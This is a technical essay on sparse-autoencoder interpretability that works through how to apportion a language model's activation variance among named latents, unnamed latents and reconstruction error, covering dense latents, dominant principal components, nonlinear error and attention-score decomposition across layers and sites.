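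Counting latents can mislead because their variances can differ greatly. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 live latents, each with an activation of 10 whenever it is active. A latent that is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, with activation $a$, has a variance of $p(1-p)a^2$. One latent active on 40% of tokens therefore has about as much variance as 240 latents, each active on 0.1% of tokens, combined.

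| Group (hypothetical) | Latents | Active on | Variance of each | Share of summed variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 7,000 | 0.1% of tokens | 0.1 | 41% |
| Unnamed, rare | 2,970 | 0.1% of tokens | 0.1 | 17% |
| Unnamed, dense | 30 | 40% of tokens | 24 | 42% |

The nameable share is 70%, but the named latents supply only 41% of the variance in the dictionary's reconstruction. If the dictionary reproduces 80% of the activation's variance, the named latents account for 33% of the activation's variance, the unnamed latents for 47%, and the reconstruction error for 20%. Naming the 30 dense latents would raise the nameable share to just 70.3%, but it would double the activation variance that named latents account for, to 66%.

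### A variance account for one site

The same calculation works for a real dictionary, with one complication. Let $x$ be the activation at a site and $\bar{x}$ its average over the sample text. Put the latents that pass the naming test in a group $N$ and the rest in a group $U$. Their contributions to the reconstruction, measured from their averages, are

$$n = \sum_{i \in N} (f_i - \bar{f}_i)\, d_i, \qquad u = \sum_{j \in U} (f_j - \bar{f}_j)\, d_j$$

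where $f_i$ is a latent's activation and $d_i$ its decoder direction. With $e$ for the reconstruction error, also measured from its average, $x - \bar{x} = n + u + e$. Squaring the lengths and averaging over tokens gives the total variance:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\lVert n \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert u \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert e \rVert^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[n \cdot u] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(n+u) \cdot e]$$

Dividing the first three terms by $V$ gives the named part, the unnamed-latent part and the reconstruction error. A dead latent contributes nothing, so the result is now the same whether we count all latents or only live ones.

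The three parts add up to 100% only if the last two terms are zero. The final term is zero when the decoder is the best least-squares fit to the latents' activations, because the error is then uncorrelated with every latent. Trained SAEs only approximate this, and an L1 penalty, which shrinks activations, makes the approximation worse. The overlap between named and unnamed latents is the larger problem. It equals

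$$2\,\mathbb{E}[n \cdot u] = 2 \sum_{i \in N} \sum_{j \in U} \text{Cov}(f_i, f_j)\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

and disappears if every named latent is either perpendicular to or uncorrelated with every unnamed one. A dictionary with more latents than dimensions can't have all its directions perpendicular, so some overlap is likely.

Dense latents overlap especially strongly. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) that dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, one for each end of a single line. Suppose the value along such a line is +10 on half of all tokens and −10 on the other half, so its variance is 100. Each latent is active on half the tokens and has a variance of 25. The other 50 comes from their overlap, so if people can name only one of the two latents, half the variance can't be clearly counted as named or unnamed.

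One solution is to give each part half of its overlap with each other part, by computing the named part as $\mathbb{E}[n \cdot (x - \bar{x})]/V$ and the other two in the same way. The parts then add up to 100%. For example, if the three squared terms are 50%, 20% and 20% and the named–unnamed overlap is 10%, the parts become 55%, 25% and 20%. Splitting the overlap equally is a convention, so a report should also give the range for the named part, which here is 50% to 60%. Overlap can be negative when named and unnamed latents partly cancel. The squared terms then add up to more than 100%, and a single part can be negative.

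#### When one direction dominates the variance

In many models, the total variance is itself a poor yardstick. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report that between 70% and 99.9% of the residual stream's variance in middle layers lies along one direction, the first principal component. The cause is a few extremely large values, called massive activations, that appear on a few tokens, often the first in the text. An SAE reconstructs this direction almost perfectly, which hides its errors elsewhere. If $w$ is the direction's share of the variance, the unexplained fractions combine as

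$$\text{unexplained}_{\text{total}} = w \cdot \text{unexplained}_{\text{first}} + (1-w) \cdot \text{unexplained}_{\text{rest}}$$

The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the first component.

This can create a false difference between layers. In Pythia-1.4B, the first component has 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at layer 23, the last. If the SAEs at layers 12 and 23 both missed 25% of the variance outside this component, the total unexplained variance would be under 2% at layer 12 and about 22% at layer 23, and the error would seem concentrated at the output. The named share can be misleading in the same way, because a single label such as "first token in the text" could count as naming over 90% of the variance at a middle layer.

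Removing the first component from $n$, $u$, $e$ and $x$ before computing the parts fixes this. How much the removal matters depends on how the SAEs were trained and on which tokens the evaluation includes. In the first Gemma Scope release, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the unexplained fraction outside the component is typically only 1.02 to 1.05 times the total unexplained fraction. The ratio is 2.1 in Gemma Scope 2. It is about 99 in a release for Qwen models, but excluding the most extreme activations lowers it to about 1.03.

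### Dense latents

Dense latents are a natural place to look for unnamed computation, because a handful of them can outweigh thousands of rare ones and they are usually hard to name from the text that activates them. Researchers have disagreed about whether dense latents represent something in the model or are a by-product of training.

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents depend on the residual stream or appear whatever an SAE is trained on. They trained an SAE on the residual stream at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer, and zeroed the activations in the subspace spanned by its dense latents. A new SAE trained on what remained learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Dense latents therefore depend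 on particular directions in the residual stream. The test doesn't show that those directions have a meaning people could state, and it covers only one layer.

Sun and colleagues then looked for types of dense latent in the Gemma Scope dictionaries at every layer of the same model:

| Type | What it tracks or does | Where it appears | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Sentences and paragraphs before layer 10, whole text throughout | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size |
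| Meaningful word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to function words | Early layers | AUROC above 0.75 |
| Context-binding | Whichever topic is current in this text | Middle layers | Steering towards the predicted topic succeeds over 75% of the time |
| Nullspace | Directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores | Last layers | Over 0.2 of the encoder direction in the ten weakest directions |
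| Alphabet | Next tokens that begin with a given letter | Dense only at the last layer | 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share the letter |
| Principal component | The direction with the most variance | Across layers | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Some of these names are much weaker than others. A position latent can qualify with a correlation of 0.4, which leaves most of its behaviour unexplained. The principal-component latents have only a geometric description and are generally not interpretable from their activations. Counting every latent in the table as named would therefore overstate the named part.

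The nullspace type includes some latents whose function can't be seen in text. Directions in the nullspace of the unembedding matrix can't promote any token, but they add to the length of the residual vector. Before the unembedding, the model rescales that vector to a standard length, so a large value in one of these directions shrinks the rest of the vector and makes the prediction less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed one such pair of latents, the entropy (spread) of the model's predictions fell, but it fell much less when they held the rescaling fixed. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, and their function is unknown.

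Context-binding latents may have no fixed meaning to name. One pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues amplified each latent in such pairs and asked a language model judge which of the two latents' activating examples the resulting text resembled. For 11 pairs from layers 12 to 17, the judge found the answer unclear in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts. The ordinary naming procedure, which collects snippets from many documents, would probably fail on these latents even if "the current topic" were a correct description. The researchers can't rule out that the latents instead represent some abstract property that nobody has recognised.

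The fraction of dense latents in the dictionary is steady from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. At layer 25, 21 alphabet latents make up 20% of the dense latents, so there are about 105 dense latents in total. They are less than 1% of the dictionary, but each is active on at least a tenth of tokens, so on average at least ten are active per token.

There are more dense latents near the output, but not necessarily more unnamed ones. At layer 25, alphabet latents make up 20% of the dense latents and nullspace latents make up 40%, so the two types could cover up to 60%. Across the whole model, Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half. If both figures are right, the unexplained fraction is probably higher in earlier layers than at the end. Sun and colleagues also suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of many rare concepts, and that others mix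 several dense signals. In the second case, people might be able to name a direction in the subspace but not the latents that span it.

#### Influential latents that differ between training runs

Another approach is to rank latents by how much removing each one worsens the model's predictions, then check whether the top ones have names. In a middle layer, this can produce a convincing but false result. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same activations from different random starts. In five models with a dominant first component, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most influential latents, depending on the model, had no counterpart in another run. For 50 latents chosen at random, the figure was 19 to 27.

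They attribute this to the TopK objective, which allows many ways to build the dominant direction. A single latent can lie along it, or dozens can each cover a part, with their other components cancelling out. Removing one of these partial latents disrupts the cancellation and damages the model, even though the latent may not correspond to anything the model represents. Each dictionary had between 38 and 106 of these partial latents, about 1% of its live latents.

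These latents are also hard to describe. In Pythia-1.4B, a Qwen model wrote descriptions of the 100 most influential latents and a Mistral model scored them. The average AUROC was 0.551, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers removed the first component before training, the average for the new top 100 was 0.732. With the Qwen and Mistral models' roles swapped, the average rose from 0.669 to 0.743. Scores also rose in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the two other Pythia models they tested, but fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

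The problem occurs only at certain layers. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the first component is small, 96% of the 50 most influential latents recurred in other runs without any correction. An auditor comparing layers would therefore find important, nameless latents in the middle of the model but not at the end, and might mistake an effect of SAE training for a concentration of unnamed computation. With an existing dictionary, excluding latents whose squared cosine similarity to the first component is at least 0.01 removes most of the problem. This excludes between 0.7% and 3.9% of live latents.

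### Reconstruction error

Error is different from an unnamed latent, because some of it would have a name if a better dictionary represented it. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Smith and Tegmark separated the part of the error that a linear map can predict from the activation itself:

$$e = Bx + r$$

Here $B$ is the fitted map (without its constant) and $r$ is the nonlinear error, the part $B$ fails to predict. They fitted $B$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The map typically predicted about half of a dictionary's error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries.

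At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, wider dictionaries had less linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as long as L0 did. This suggests that the linear error includes concepts that a wider dictionary would learn, while the nonlinear error includes something that width doesn't fix. A better encoder, which chose the active latents with a slower search, reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

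Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one layer 20 dictionary. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of its input unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five points lower on an automated interpretability test. These differences are modest and don't justify treating the nonlinear part as wholly unnameable. In the variance account, the error is best read as an upper limit on what is missing, because a wider dictionary would move an unknown share of it to the named part.

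#### Error by layer

There is little evidence on where nonlinear error is worst. It seemed to fall somewhat as SAE width increased in an earlier and a later layer of each Gemma model (5 and 19 in the 2B version, 9 and 31 in the 9B version), but not in the two middle layers. This could mean that the middle of the model has more structure that SAEs can't learn, but the release includes few SAEs at the earlier and later layers, and Engels and colleagues call the difference uncertain.

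They did profile a related measure across all layers, namely how well a linear map predicts the size of the error on each token. If the error were a sum of sparse, nearly perpendicular concepts that the SAE hadn't learned, a linear map should predict its size well. In Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, predictability was low in the first few layers, rose to an $R^2$ between 0.8 and 0.95 for most of the depth, and dropped steeply in the last few layers. By that reasoning, the error near the output contains fewer missing concepts of this kind. The low predictability in the early layers has a simpler explanation, at least in Gemma 2 9B, where token identity predicts the size of the error better than the activation does. Neither result measures how large the error is, so the profile can't show which layers contain most of it.

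*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by He, Wang and colleagues, provides a more direct comparison, using SAEs trained at every layer and all three sites of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. In the smaller model, replacing activations with residual-stream or MLP SAE reconstructions preserved performance well at layers 0 and 1, much less well at layers 2 to 4, and gradually better from layer 5 on. The team suggests that layers 2 to 4 are a transitional stage in which the model mixes features heavily. Massive activations are another possible cause, since early MLPs write them into the residual stream. Measuring the first component's share at each layer would help distinguish the two explanations.

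A single dictionary can misleadingly suggest that unnamed computation is concentrated in one layer. In the same study, the attention dictionary with about 65,000 latents at layer 2 of Qwen3-1.7B explained unusually little variance at both sparsity levels, but the one with about 16,000 latents wasn't an outlier. The layer's activations were the same for both, so the extra error is more likely a training problem than a property of the layer.

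#### Error by site

The sites rank differently depending on the measure. In Qwen3-4B, dictionaries for the MLP outputs of intermediate layers explained notably less variance than those for the residual stream and attention outputs. But in both Qwen3 models, replacing attention outputs with their reconstructions harmed predictions most. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found roughly equal unexplained variance at the three sites, but replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction increased loss the most.

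Several differences could explain the conflict. The Qwen3 study reads attention outputs after $W_O$, while Gemma Scope reads them before it. The measures of harm may also differ. Lieberum and colleagues report the raw increase in loss, while He and colleagues describe how far the Qwen3 models' original performance recovers. If recovery is relative to removing the activation altogether, a small increase in loss can still look like poor recovery at a site the model barely depends on. The high explained variance in Qwen3's residual stream may also be inflated, since one direction strongly dominates in other Qwen models. The MLP outputs may look worse in the middle layers only because they have no dominant direction to raise their scores.

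#### Loss recovered in GPT-2 Small

Kissane and colleagues reported that, of their attention dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, the one at layer 0 recovered 99% of the loss and 97% of its latents were nameable. At layer 8, the figures were 76% and 60%. The products of each pair, 96% and 46%, have no meaning and don't measure how much of each layer people understand.

The share is based on the number of latents, and loss recovered is measured for the whole dictionary, so the named 60% at layer 8 might account for nearly all of the recovered 76% or very little of it. Removing the named and unnamed latents separately wouldn't show how much each group contributes, because the two increases in loss need not add up to the increase from removing both.

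The percentages also have different baselines at each layer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that setting the attention output to zero raises the loss by 2.0 at layer 0 and by 0.05 at layer 8. The 1% that the layer 0 dictionary fails to recover would then raise the loss by 0.02, while the 24% that the layer 8 dictionary fails to recover would raise it by only 0.012, so the error at layer 0 would be more harmful despite the better percentage.

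### Attention patterns

Even a perfect dictionary of attention outputs, with a name for every latent, would not explain how each head's attention weights were computed. In the example about suspects aged 16, the latent's name doesn't explain why the head attended to "16" instead of "suspects".

A head makes this choice by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it could attend to. The comparison gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights. If a residual-stream dictionary describes both tokens, the score between positions $t$ and $s$ is, apart from normalisation and any position encoding,

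$$q_t \cdot k_s \approx \sum_i \sum_j f_i(x_t)\, f_j(x_s)\; (W_Q d_i) \cdot (W_K d_j)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. Each term pairs one latent at the current token with one at the other. With 50 active latents at each token, there are 2,500 pairs, along with further terms for the reconstruction error on both sides. Named latents don't automatically give named pairs. The weights also depend on the scores of all the other tokens, so an explanation of why a head attends to one token has to cover why it scores the alternatives lower.

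*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) decomposed the scores of head 0 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small on sentences like the ones about John and Mary. Most pairs contributed almost nothing, except those that matched the same property in the query and the key: the repeated name, the name's position, or the name that correctly completes the sentence. Other ways of building the dictionaries gave patterns that were less sparse and harder to interpret.

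Later attempts show why this may be difficult to extend. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) tries to describe attention latents with rules about the latents at earlier tokens. Some rules depend on a balance between pairs of latents that raise the score and pairs that lower it, and the paper leaves readable descriptions of these rules to future work. It also finds that the latents that matter for a head's output are not necessarily the ones that determine where it attends, so names for a head's outputs may not explain its attention pattern.

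*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further to make its attention sparse. In one example, the model has to find the opposite of "large", and latents related to "large" and "opposite" explain why a later token attends to an earlier one. The explanation is unusually clear, but it applies to the retrained model and may not carry over to the original. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) extracts the matching directions from the queries and keys without a trained dictionary, but people would still have to name those directions.

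An attention pattern is a set of weights between tokens and isn't part of the output vector being decomposed. Its nameable share therefore couldn't simply be added to the variance total and would need its own measure, such as the fraction of score differences between tokens that named pairs account for.

### Where the candidates point

The candidates for unnamed computation are spread across several layers and sites. Dense latents are most numerous in the last two layers, but many of those at the very end fall into a known type. Reconstruction looks worst in layers 2 to 4 of one Qwen3 model, in the middle MLP outputs of another, and at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small's attention. Unexplained attention patterns can occur in any layer with attention heads. Some apparent concentrations, such as the influential latents in middle layers, are at least partly artifacts of how SAEs handle one dominant direction.

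These studies are evidence against confident claims that the unnamed computation sits in a single location, but they are too patchy to show that it is spread evenly. They use different models, sites and measures, and none provides the full variance account at every layer and site of one model. Gemma Scope has the dictionaries for such a study, and the dominant direction has little effect on its first release.

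The study should compare MLP and attention outputs, because residual-stream dictionaries would count the same unnamed direction repeatedly. If layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B writes an unnamed direction and no later layer removes it, that direction could appear in the unnamed part of 37 residual-stream dictionaries. The model has 84 MLP and attention outputs, so if each contributed equally, each would have 1.2% of the unnamed total. A site with 10% would be a real concentration if it still had the largest share when the researchers trained a second dictionary from a different random start.

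Contributions to that total should be measured by their effect on the model's predictions as well as by variance. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues found that both parts of the reconstruction error raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size, so variance is a fair guide there. Variance is a poor guide for directions that the unembedding matrix ignores, because they account for a substantial part of the residual stream's norm but have little direct effect on the next token. An account based on variance alone could therefore locate the unnamed computation in a layer where most of the unnamed activity has little effect on the predictions.
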